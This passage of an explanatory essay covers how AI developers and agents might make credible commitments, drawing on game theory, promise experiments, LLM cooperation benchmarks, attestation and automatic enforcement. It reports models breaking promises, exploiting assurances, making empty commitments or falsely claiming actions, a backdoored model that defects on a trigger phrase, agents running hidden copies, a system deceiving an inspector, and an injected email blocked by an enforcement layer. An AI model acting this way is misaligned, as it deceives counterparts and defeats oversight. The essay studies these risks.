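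A better punishment compensates the victim. Suppose that after cheating, B must cooperate for one round while A defects, and then both return to cooperating. A gets 5 in that round and has no reason to waive the penalty. B gets 0, but accepts this if *w* is at least 1/3, because the alternative is mutual defection. The penalty deters B from cheating if *w* is at least 2/3. This is higher than the 0.5 needed for permanent retaliation, but the threat is much easier to believe. For two developers, it might mean that the one that broke a slowdown has to pause while the other catches up. If the wronged developer resumed racing instead, it would suffer much of the harm from its own retaliation.

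### Parties that can change their names

A bad reputation doesn't deter someone who can escape it. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem on the internet, where people can change names. In their model, players meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, and after every round some leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full record of every name. When names are permanent, the players can sustain complete cooperation by punishing only those who broke the rules in the previous round. But if players can change names freely, a cheat can avoid the punishment by returning as a newcomer.

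The community can respond by treating newcomers badly. If established players defect against every newcomer, and newcomers are still expected to cooperate, a cheat who takes a new name loses 3 in the next round. With the running payoffs, this again deters cheating if *w* is at least 2/3. But honest newcomers suffer the same loss, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium sustains substantially more cooperation than this one.

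Charging an entry fee for each name would let the community trust newcomers at once, but would shut out people who have little to gain from joining. Friedman and Resnick instead propose a certificate that gives each person one name per community for life. The name need not reveal who the person is, but the person cannot start again under a new one.

AI agents make the problem harder because an operator can copy and retrain them as well as rename them. Suppose an agent normally has one dealing per round and *w* is 0.9. Losing its good name would reduce its payoff by 18, so it has no reason to cheat for a gain of 2. But if the operator runs ten copies under that name, and each cheats a different partner in the same round, the copies gain 20 in total before any partner can warn the others. A certificate for such an agent would need to limit how many dealings it can have open at once.

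An honest record is evidence about the version of an AI model that earned it, and a retrained version with the same name may behave quite differently. After a breach, the operator can retire the version responsible and ask for a fresh start for its successor. The threat of exclusion may not deter the model either, if it doesn't care what happens to its name or to later versions. It therefore makes more sense to attach the record to the operator, which decides which version to run and loses business if people stop trusting the operator. A small operator can still close one company and open another, but a leading AI developer would find this much harder because its staff and data centres would be easy to recognise under any name.

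## Promises without penalties in experiments

When people want someone to rely on them, they often just make a promise. According to standard game theory, A should ignore B's promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if B can break it without penalty. B still gets more by defecting than by cooperating, and has as much reason to make the promise when planning to break it as when planning to keep it. Game theorists call such messages "cheap talk".

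In experiments going back to the 1970s, talking beforehand greatly increased cooperation among players, even when nothing held them to what they said. More recently, researchers have run experiments to find out why, and whether language models behave the same way.

### Why people keep their word

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) gave students in California a game that resembles Hume's story of the two farmers. If A stays out, both players get $5. If A goes in, B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gives B $10. It gives A $12, or nothing if the die shows a one, which averages $10. An A who ends up with nothing can't tell whether B took the $14 or rolled a one. In some sessions, B could first write A a message.

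If A expected B to be selfish, A would stay out, like Hume's first farmer. Yet Charness and Dufwenberg found much more cooperation when B had promised to roll. The students might have behaved well because the experimenters could see their choices. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind rerun designed to remove that concern. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from the original results.

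Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is guilt aversion, people's dislike of disappointing others. Let *t* be the probability that B thinks A assigns to B's rolling, and let *g* be B's sensitivity to guilt. If B doesn't roll, A gets nothing, though B thinks she expected 10*t*, and guilt reduces B's payoff from 14 to 14 − 10*gt*. Rolling pays B 10, so B does better by rolling if *gt* is above 0.4. If *t* is 50%, B will roll only if *g* is above 0.8. If a promise raises *t* to 80%, *g* need only be above 0.5. On this account, the promise works by raising A's expectations, so B should feel the same guilt if someone else had raised them.

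Alternatively, people may dislike breaking their own word, whatever the other person expects. These explanations are hard to tell apart because making a promise usually also raises the other person's expectations. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated them by changing some people's partners after they had made their promises. The experiment involved 192 students in Jena, Germany, and each round had four steps.

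1. Two students exchanged short written messages. Most promised to roll if they got the chance.
2. The computer picked one of them at random to decide between rolling and not rolling, for the same amounts as before but in euros.
3. In half of the pairs, the decider got a new partner who had been writing to someone else. The decider knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier messages. The partner didn't know.
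4. The decider chose.

Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time when they faced the person they had promised, and 54% of the time when they faced a new partner who held another student's promise. Both kinds of partner had the same reason to expect a roll, and deciders believed that they expected about the same. Deciders who cared only about expectations should therefore have treated them alike. Another student's promise made almost no difference, since deciders who had promised rolled 52% of the time for new partners who had received no promise.

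The computer chose the switched pairs at random, so the difference between 73% and 54% can't be due to honest people promising more readily. Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their promises for their own sake. That seems right but may not be the whole explanation. In a later experiment, reported in *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg 2008), B could send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and people behaved much as they did without messages. If people simply hated breaking their word, a ready-made promise should have worked about as well as one they wrote themselves. Charness and Dufwenberg thought the results mainly supported guilt aversion.

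Such a promise helps a party that has to go first. With these payoffs, A should go in if B is more than 50% likely to roll. Going in is worth 5.4 on average at 54%, barely more than the 5 for staying out, but 7.3 at 73%. More than a quarter of the promisors broke their word to the person they had given it to, for a gain of only €4. We can't tell from this how many would keep it if they stood to gain a decisive lead over a rival.

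The people who have to keep an organisation's promise are often not the people who made it. They may feel no more bound by it than the deciders in Vanberg's experiment felt by a promise another student had made.

### How language models play a single round

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in four games where each player gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate.

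- In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0.
- In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put a point into a pot. The pot grows by half, and all three share it equally.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus $2 and the other gets the lower price minus $2. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to $2.
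- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. All except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

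Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. Defecting is the correct way to do that, at least in the prisoner's dilemma, so the result is better evidence that the models understood the games than that they are selfish.

The new tests also complicate the claim that reasoning makes models less cooperative. Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which reasoning models cooperated less than others. But in the new tests, Qwen3-30B and the version of Gemini without reasoning defected too. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text that earlier models produced while reasoning. If so, switching off a model's reasoning would not restore any cooperativeness it had lost.

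The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models what to do in 1,535 stories about high-stakes decisions, all written by a language model. Of these stories, 490 were prisoner's dilemmas. In one, a manager at an AI company must decide whether to delay a product until its safety work is finished, while a rival faces the same choice. The researchers paired each model's answer for one side with its own answer for the other. Both sides cooperated in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 98% of them and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%.

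When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of mutual cooperation fell from 98% to zero. On average across models, 91% of these games ended in mutual defection. A party that has seen a rival's model cooperate under one kind of prompt therefore has little reason to expect it to cooperate under another.

Nobody gained or lost anything from these choices, whereas Vanberg's students could lose a few real euros by keeping their word. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Cobben and colleagues had another model look for signs of such suspicion in the written reasoning of ten models and found them in only 0.34% of cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model could suspect a test without writing it down.

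### Telling a model what the other side will do

Cobben and colleagues also tried adding a few sentences to the stories. In one version, the other party says in a private message that it intends to take the action that is best for both. In another, it has signed a binding contract to do so, with penalties. They tested six models on all the games, including some easier than the prisoner's dilemma. Without any addition, the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 62% of the time. Both additions raised this figure overall, but the contract did so by only three percentage points.

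The same assurances backfired in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, but if both go straight they crash, which is the worst outcome for both. Crashes rose from 6% to 26% when each model read that the other intended to swerve, and to 38% when it read that the other had signed a contract to swerve. The models seem to have relied on these assurances and exploited them by going straight, just as B exploits an A that has deleted "defect".

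A real binding contract would have prevented these crashes, because both drivers would have had to swerve. But the contract was only a sentence in each model's prompt, and that sentence mentioned only the other party's obligation. The experiment shows how models respond to being told that someone else has made a commitment, but it can't show whether they would keep one of their own.

Adding a sentence in which a respected mediator privately recommends the best action for both raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, more than any other addition. A recommendation doesn't make defection any less profitable in a prisoner's dilemma, so the models were probably just inclined to follow advice. A rival could easily instruct its own model to ignore the mediator.

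### Promises between language models

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, measured more directly whether models do what they told another agent they would do. Two copies of the same model have to cross a small board of red and blue squares. To move onto a square, a player must give up a chip of that colour, but one player starts with no blue chips and the other with no red ones. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip it has left.

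In the main version of the game, a player can promise to pay for one of the other player's later moves in return for a similar promise. When the time comes, it can refuse and keep the chip. The models failed to honour 32% of these promises on average, but the rate varied greatly between models.

| Model | Promises not honoured |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% |
| Llama Maverick | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% |
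| Qwen-3-235B | 39% |
| Llama Scout | 53% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% |

Some of these players had run out of the right chips, so the figures overstate deliberate cheating. Other features of the game may have made the models more honest than they would be in a one-off deal with a stranger. A player that refused to hand over chips might need the other's help a few moves later, and each model played against a copy of itself.

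Suppose A must cooperate first in the running example. A gets 3 if B keeps its promise, 0 if B breaks it, and 1 if A refuses to go first. Going first is therefore worthwhile if B is more than one-third likely to keep its promise. If these rates applied here, A would do better on average by going first with five of the six models, but with Qwen-3-30B it would get only 0.18 on average. A would learn much more from knowing which model B is using than from hearing B's promise. However, B would have to prove which model it was running, and the rates might be quite different if B could gain more by cheating.

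### Who enforces the agreement?

Tewolde and colleagues then added four arrangements that, in theory, allow even selfish players to cooperate. They rescaled the scores so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. They also simulated a population in which models that score well become more common, except under reputation, where the method didn't apply. The table gives the average over the four games.

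| Arrangement | All models equally common | After better-scoring models spread | What an outsider has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.02 | Nothing |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | Nothing, if players can see each other's moves |
| Reputation | 0.23 to 0.32 | – | Supply true records |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 | Make the moves of players who delegate |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 | Transfer the agreed payments |

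The two most successful arrangements both depend on an outsider. In the contract version, each model proposes a set of payments, the models vote, and the winning contract takes effect if everyone accepts it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a contract might require a lone defector to pay the cooperator 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator then earns a player 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector also earns 1.5, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Cooperation is therefore better whatever the other player does. But a player who has defected has no reason to hand over the money, so the contract needs an outside enforcer. In the experiment, the rules of the game filled that role by transferring the money automatically.

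The mediator has less power. Each model can let the mediator choose for it, by a rule announced in advance. A good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. This is much like the copy-checking program, except that a trusted third party runs it. The mediator never punishes anyone, but a player who has delegated can no longer defect. Unlike the mediator in the Chicken experiment, which gives advice, this one acts for the players who delegate.

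Repetition can sustain cooperation without such help. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, above the 50% that cooperation requires in the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs. The average of 0.59 partly reflects weaker players, and cooperation became almost complete once better-scoring models had replaced them. That is encouraging for a large market of AI agents, where people can stop using a model that does badly, but two rival states or developers can't replace each other in this way.

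Reputation was much less effective, although in theory it can work. The models met new partners each round and could see how those partners had behaved. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, and giving them more history made matters worse. A record deters cheating only if other players reward good conduct, which these models mostly didn't do.

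Wyse and colleagues also tested contracts, which the players negotiated before they began to move. In the most successful type, the players agreed which squares each would supply chips for, and a language model turned the agreement into a structured list. The game's software then moved the chips automatically, and a player without enough chips immediately scored zero. With these contracts, the players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The models wrote the terms themselves, but they didn't have to choose to keep them, because the software carried them out.

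Another type of contract stayed in ordinary language, and at each turn a judge model read the whole negotiation and decided whether the contract covered the move. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal 79% of the time with the structured contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with the ordinary-language one. Both types of contract had an enforcer and covered about the same number of squares, usually not quite enough to finish. The players still needed to make further deals, and those with the ordinary-language contract made half as many as those with the structured one. When they turned down a trade, they nearly always cited the contract as a reason they didn't need it.

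## What an AI system could prove about its own future conduct

Some language models keep their promises to other agents much more often than others do. Knowing which model B's AI agent uses would therefore help A decide whether to trust the agent, but B has a strong incentive to name an honest model even if its agent uses a different one.

Suppose A and B each run an AI agent on a shared computer cluster, and each agent offers to give up the freedom to take more than half the machines. To rely on the offer from B's agent, A needs to know which system the agent is, how it will act, and that it will be in control when machines are claimed. A also needs to know that B won't get around the promise by using another agent or a later version.

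### Which system it is

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file by a standard procedure. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. If B publishes the hash of its model's weights (the billions of numbers set by training), anyone who later receives the weights can check that they match. But nobody can tell from the hash what the model does. If the hash changes, they can't tell whether B retrained the model to cheat or fixed a small fault.

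The hash also doesn't show that B's agent is using those weights. To check this, A can ask for an attestation, a signed statement by a secure chip about which software it is running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used attestation to prove that an agent had applied a published safety filter to its answers (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*).

1. B loads the program into an isolated part of a machine, which protects it from other software there. The platform computes a hash of the program as it loads.
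2. The program receives A's message and produces an answer.
3. The platform signs a statement that contains the program's hash and a hash of the message and answer. B has no access to the signing key.
4. A checks the signature against a key that the chip maker or cloud company has published, and compares the program's hash with one computed from the published source code.

Jin and colleagues altered the filter, the signed statement or the answer 210 times, and the check caught every change. Signing took about a tenth of a second. But running in isolation made the agent's answers 25% to 38% slower and required a server that cost about 18 times as much per hour.

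The language model, GPT-5.1, ran on outside computers, so the statement covered only the program that called the model. To attest the model as well, B would need secure graphics processors. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of the field, cites measurements in which NVIDIA's H100 processors lost only 4–8% of their speed in secure mode, though researchers have mostly tested models with at most 70 billion weights.

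A no longer has to take B's word for what is running, but must instead trust the chip maker or cloud company, as well as anyone with physical access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes attacks published in 2025 in which people with physical access to a machine could extract secrets from its secure hardware, and notes that machines in guarded data centres are safer. A guarded data centre gives A little protection if B hosts its own agent, because B then has physical access. A would do better to insist on a host that neither party controls.

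Rivals may also trust different chip makers. CrossGuard, a system described in *AI Identity* (2026), lets secure hardware from Intel and AMD verify each other, but each party then depends on both companies.

An attestation describes a single moment, and B could present an old one. Forough and colleagues therefore consider attestation insufficient without evidence that it is fresh. A can get this evidence by choosing a random number and requiring a new attestation to include it.

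### How that system will act

B could seal a promise with a cryptographic commitment. B writes a message, adds some random characters, and publishes the hash of the two together. Nobody can work out the message from the hash. When B later reveals the message and the random characters, everyone can check that B hasn't changed them. But the commitment doesn't constrain what B does. If both parties seal the word "cooperate" and later reveal it, either can still defect.

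Sealing a message is more useful when the message is itself the act, as a bid is in an auction. If the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, an auctioneer who sees the bids can invent one just below the highest to raise the price. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) points out that cryptographic commitments can help prevent this.

For other acts, A has to predict what B's agent will do. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways advanced AI systems might make credible commitments to each other. They might be transparent, build a more capable arbitrator, form networks of trust, set up automatic devices, delegate to agents with different incentives, or rely on repeated dealings. Early AI safety researchers often assumed transparency because they expected advanced systems to have elegant designs that other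 systems could read.

Developers instead train large neural networks, and nobody designs the details of the result. A could have every weight in B's model and still have no general way to predict what the model will do. A can run the model to see how it responds to one situation, but there are far too many possible situations to try them all. Leskelä compares this to the roundworm *C. elegans*. Researchers have mapped its 302 nerve cells but still mostly don't understand them. The comparison is a little unfair, because a map of the worm's wiring doesn't give the strength of each connection, whereas A would have all the weights and could run the network.

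A could therefore test the model instead of reading it. For example, A could simulate a thousand chances to betray a partner. If the model never took one, A could be 95% confident that the model defects less than about 0.3% of the time in situations like those. That is much better than A needs in the running example.

But the real interaction may differ from the tests. B could have trained the model to defect only when it reads a certain phrase, which A has no reason to try. Cobben and colleagues found that a model's conduct can depend heavily on wording even without such a trick.

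B may also refuse to hand over weights that were expensive to produce. Secure hardware can solve this part of the problem by running the tests on B's weights and attesting to the results without revealing the weights to A. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work that does this for safety audits.

Without such evidence, A has little reason to assume B's agent will behave well. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that agents built on current language models broke contracts when convenient, and concluded that the agents would need real institutional incentives to comply.

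More capable systems may be able to inspect one another. Leskelä suggests that they might understand intelligence well enough to redesign themselves so that others can read them. They would have a reason to do so, because a system that can make credible commitments gets more cooperation. It may also be easier to find a hidden intention in a network than to hide one.

Leskelä also warns that a system could arrange a betrayal in the outside world before making itself readable, and that a more capable system might be able to deceive a less capable inspector. Several systems could jointly build an arbitrator with much more computing power than any of them, but the resources it required would have to be worth less than the cooperation.

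There is still little evidence for the optimistic view. The models that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested could often predict what a short program would do, but predicting what a system will do from its billions of weights is much harder.

### Promises an agent has no means to keep

Even a perfect understanding of the weights wouldn't be enough to prove what an agent will do, because that also depends on its tools and on when it runs. A chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" won't run again until the user writes to it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise of a later action that nothing in the agent's tools or the software around it can carry out. The agent may lack the right tool, it may not be running at the right time, or the promise may depend on someone it cannot instruct. Unlike a promise that the agent could have kept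 but broke, an empty commitment is already impossible to keep when the agent makes it.

Tang and colleagues gave four openly available models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, 293 requests to do something later. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9% of their responses failed. The models made an empty commitment in 37.2% of all responses and falsely claimed to have done something in another 8.7%.

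OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed only 4.4% of the time, usually because it told users it couldn't do what they asked. This comparison needs some caution because GPT-6.1 Sol also graded all the responses, including its own. People who checked a sample of the smaller models' responses found the grader too strict. But even after Tang and colleagues discounted every such disagreement, the smaller models failed at least 31.5% of the time.

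Adding a scheduling tool reduced the smaller models' failure rate to 14.8%, but they still made 7.6% of the promises that needed the tool without using it. Telling the models that they couldn't act between messages cut the failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. An automatic check that made the models rewrite faulty replies worked better, cutting the failure rate by 42.5 percentage points when they had no tools and by 12.5 when they had a scheduler.

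These were promises to do something, whereas a renunciation is a promise not to. An agent that never runs again cannot defect, but one that does needs a record of what it gave up. The models did especially badly with memory, failing on 82% of requests to remember something for next time when they had no tools. If B's agent keeps nothing between sessions, it may promise restraint today and have no record of the promise tomorrow. A can find this out by checking the agent's tools and settings, which an attestation can also cover, without having to predict anything.

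### Whether that system will be in control

A predictable agent doesn't help A if B can override it. The parties can deal with this by giving control of the means of defecting to a program that neither can override.

A smart contract, which runs on a ledger that no single party controls, can back a commitment with money by making payments automatically under agreed conditions. In an example from Sun and colleagues, two drivers at a crossing follow a signal that sometimes tells one of them to go cautiously when going fast would raise that driver's payoff by 1. A driver can remove this temptation by committing to destroy a stake worth more than 1 if they disobey. The stake serves as a hostage that the other party doesn't have to hold.

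The program still has to detect disobedience. It can check a payment on its own ledger, but someone has to report what happened at a crossing or on a cluster of computers, and that person may lie or take a bribe. Sun and colleagues also describe how the operators who set the order of the ledger's transactions can look at other people's transactions first and insert profitable ones of their own. A stake deters only those who can't gain more by giving it up, and Sun and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which someone exploited such an imbalance and caused a loss of $20 million.

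Sun and colleagues also considered mathematical proofs that a computer has run a program correctly. These need no trusted chip, but in 2023 they slowed down models by a factor of 10 to 20, even at the size of GPT-2, which was already small and old. In 2026, Jin and colleagues still describe such proofs as prohibitive and use secure hardware instead, which takes less computing time but requires trusting the company behind it.

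*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) extends automatic enforcement beyond the ledger. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which both parties verify by attestation before they sign a contract. The Airlock holds whatever the parties want to protect, such as money or a document, and the agent can act only through it. For each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract, and the Airlock blocks the action if the proof is wrong.

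In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip for at most €2,000. The agent may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the agent can't prove that the booking is allowed, and the Airlock blocks it. The agent then asks for a rating, and the hotel gets a 5. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that too.

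The family doesn't need to know anything about the agent's weights or motives. The agent is much like a player who has deleted "defect", except that the contract can cover almost any action that passes through the Airlock. The parties still have to trust the Airlock's software, the chip it runs on, and the descriptions of what each tool does. They also have to write down exactly what they want, which is often difficult. Ciliberto and colleagues have worked out the method for one agent under one contract, so extending it to two agents that bind each other would take further work.

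*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a different check for agents on shared high-performance computers. Its system, AEGIS, attests whether an agent's observed actions have kept to its authorised job, and looks for patterns across agents on the same cluster. This would help A notice that B's agent was taking too many machines, but it is a form of verification and doesn't guarantee what the agent will do next.

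### Proving that an agent has forgotten

Secure hardware also lets an AI system give up knowledge, which people cannot do at will. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but after inspecting it, the buyer already has it. Schlegel and Sun (2025) argue in *Conditional Recall* that an AI agent could inspect the information inside secure hardware, under a program that deletes everything if the buyer declines. An attestation shows the seller beforehand that the hardware is running this program.

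Forgetting can even benefit the party that forgets. In one of Schlegel and Sun's examples, the same customer visits a shop on two days and wants one item each day. The most he would pay is the same on both days, and the shopkeeper knows only that it is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. If she remembers him, she can infer from a purchase on the first day that he would accept a higher price on the second. He foresees this, so he is reluctant to buy on the first day.

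Her best plan is then to charge 0.30 on the first day, and on the second day 0.60 if he bought and 0.30 if he didn't. He buys on the first day only if the item is worth at least 0.60 to him. There is a 40% chance of this, and she then earns 0.90 over the two days. There is a 30% chance that the item is worth between 0.30 and 0.60 to him, in which case he waits and she earns 0.30. On average she earns 0.45. If he knows that she will forget him, he has no reason to turn down a price below what the item is worth to him. She can charge 0.50 each day, sell half the time, and earn 0.50 on average over the two days. By renouncing the freedom to use what she learns, she earns about 11% more.

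Two rivals could use the same method to compare secrets. Schlegel and Sun imagine generals who inspect each other's weapons, negotiate, and then forget what they saw. With AI agents in place of the generals, neither side would have to fear the other using the details in a later attack. But the result of the talks can still reveal something. If B's agent advises against any compromise, B can guess that A is weak.

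Deleting one copy also proves little if another exists. Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that a computer agent could keep hidden copies unless the technology prevents it. The secret must therefore enter the secure hardware in encrypted form, and the program must never output it.

### Binding the owner and later versions

Hidden copies of the agent are a harder problem. An attestation can show that a certain program is running on a certain chip, but not that B has no other program running elsewhere. B's attested agent could keep to its half of the cluster while a second agent, under another name, takes more machines.

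A could rule this out by watching B only if it accounted for all of B's computers. Controlling access to the cluster would be much easier. If the cluster accepts only attested agents and limits how many machines each party's agents can use in total, B gains nothing by running an unapproved copy. But both parties have to trust whoever runs the cluster.

Retraining is easier to notice because it changes the hash. A can ask for a new attestation before each interaction and stop cooperating if the model has changed. But B may have a good reason to update its model, such as fixing a security flaw, and A can't tell from the hash whether the new version will behave as well as the old one. A then has to test the model again, and those tests could miss something too.

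Agents may also hand work to other agents. Leskelä suggests that trust could spread through such a network. Two systems that can't read each other might still deal through a third that shares components with one and a history with the other. But Forough and colleagues report that no current secure hardware has a built-in way to combine the attestations of a whole chain of agents into something the user at the end can rely on.

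If B's agent promises that B will hold back but has no control over B, the promise is empty. B could delegate the decision to the agent, as shareholders do when they appoint a manager whose incentives differ from their own. But Leskelä points out that the delegation must also be credible, and it isn't if B can dismiss the agent whenever it likes.

B can usually switch the agent off as well. If B has its own password to the cluster, it can then take the machines itself. But if the only password is inside the secure hardware, B loses its access by switching the agent off. Restraint is therefore easier to guarantee than action, because no program can act on a machine without power.

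The table gives a rough verdict on what B can prove with the technology of 2026.

| What A needs to know | Can B prove it now? | Whom A still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Which system it is | Yes, for software on a particular secure chip | The chip maker or cloud company, and whoever has physical access |
| How it will act | No, only how it did on particular tests | B, not to have trained in exceptions that the tests miss |
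| That it will be in control | Yes, if every means of defecting is digital and under the program's control | The chip maker, or the people who run the ledger and report to it |
| That B and later versions are bound too | Only where someone controls access to what B has given up | The operator who controls access |

An AI agent can give up a password, a sum of money or a secret more credibly than it can promise to behave well in general. If it has no way to take the forbidden action, the other party doesn't need to predict whether it would want to. A company that gives up the freedom to train a larger model can't offer the same assurance, because it keeps the staff, chips and money it would need to start again, and none of its own agents can lock those away.

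## When the power to commit does harm

The same tools make both restraint and threats believable. An AI agent that can prove it has given up the password to half the machines on a cluster might also be able to prove that it can no longer accept less than 80% of the machines. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that when AI systems can read each other's decision-making, aggressive commitments become more credible and may therefore be more attractive.

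### Chicken with commitments

In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each must swerve or go straight. The payoffs below come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A goes straight** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

Unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, a driver who knows that the other will go straight does better to swerve, because swerving yields 1 and crashing yields −9. In two equilibria exactly one driver swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability 1/6, so they crash once in 36 games on average and each receives an average payoff of 2.67.

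Suppose the drivers can delete an option before they play. Deleting "defect" in the prisoner's dilemma only helps the other player, but here A gains by deleting "swerve", for example by throwing the steering wheel out of the window while B is watching. B then swerves, so A gets 5 and B gets 1. B could have done the same to A, so both hurry to be first. If both drivers throw out their wheels before either sees the other do it, they crash.

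The drivers may crash even if both have thought about this risk. Let *s* be A's estimate of the probability that B has already committed without A seeing it. If A commits, A gets 5(1 − *s*) − 9*s* = 5 − 14*s* on average. If A waits, A gets 1 if B has committed and, let us suppose, 3 if B hasn't, which averages 3 − 2*s*. Committing is better for A if *s* is below 1/6, so if each driver puts the chance at 10%, both commit and both get −9.

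The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a similar example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same.

### Commitment races

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described the general problem in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). His argument runs roughly as follows.

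1. Some agents choose entirely by expected consequences. They don't care how their options arose, for instance whether someone created them by making a threat.
2. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat when giving in is the best option left, unless it has enough to fear for its reputation.
3. It also threatens others whenever it expects them to give in and not retaliate.
4. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate to whoever commits later, so each agent wants to commit as early as possible.
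5. Agents that commit early know little about the world or each other. They may make commitments they would have rejected after more thought, and two such commitments can together guarantee a disaster.

An agent moves second if it already knows of the other's commitment when it makes its own, regardless of clock time. Two agents can therefore be racing to commit first years before they meet.

Kokotajlo imagines two AIs, A and B, that each resolve to punish bullies severely but define bullying differently. A thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. B uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. Suppose they have to divide twelve machines and B can use at most six. A's standard gives A eight and B four, two-thirds of what each could use. B's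 standard gives each of them six. If A insists on eight and B on six, each sees the other as a bully and they fight, although both were trying to be fair.

One objection is that people rarely carry out threats or fight damaging battles today, so AIs may not either. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could bind itself simply by altering its code, whereas people can't bind themselves for life at will. Some AIs might also be harder to retaliate against, and reputation might restrain them less. He doesn't claim to be sure the problem is big. His second premise seems the most doubtful for agents that expect many future dealings, since an agent that gives in once invites others to threaten it. The premise is more plausible when a single encounter could decide everything.

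### Ways out of the race

Conditional commitments are the obvious remedy, but they are riskier in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. The copy-checker for Chicken swerves if the other program is identical and otherwise goes straight. Two copies get 3 each, and neither player gains by submitting a different program. But if B has already committed to going straight, A's copy-checker also goes straight, and A gets −9 instead of the 1 it would have got by swerving.

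A could soften its condition and go straight unless B has committed to going straight. This prevents the crash, but if B reads A's program, it will commit to going straight and get 5. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes the same point about the two demands for 60%. Each AI could promise to withdraw its demand if the two turned out to be incompatible, but might fear that the other would exploit this by demanding more.

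A might instead refuse to yield to anyone who commits in order to exploit it. If A refuses with probability *r*, B averages 5 − 14*r* by committing, which is less than the 3 from mutual swerving when *r* is above 1/7. Refusing about 15% of the time is therefore enough to deter B, provided B knows A's policy before committing. If B commits in haste, it may not have checked the policy, and A then has to choose between accepting −9 and going back on its policy. A also has to tell exploitation from a reasonable demand, and the AIs with the twelve machines disagreed about that distinction.

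Agents can also control what they learn. If driver A can't find out that driver B has thrown away the steering wheel, B can't influence A by doing it. But if B also avoids looking, both may go straight. Looking can be risky too. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, Anthony DiGiovanni, who works on bargaining between AI systems, considers an agent named Bob who can read another agent's program before choosing his own. The other agent, Alice, has a reason to make her program demand more from anyone who reads it first, because they are probably willing to adapt. Bob may therefore prefer to commit without looking.

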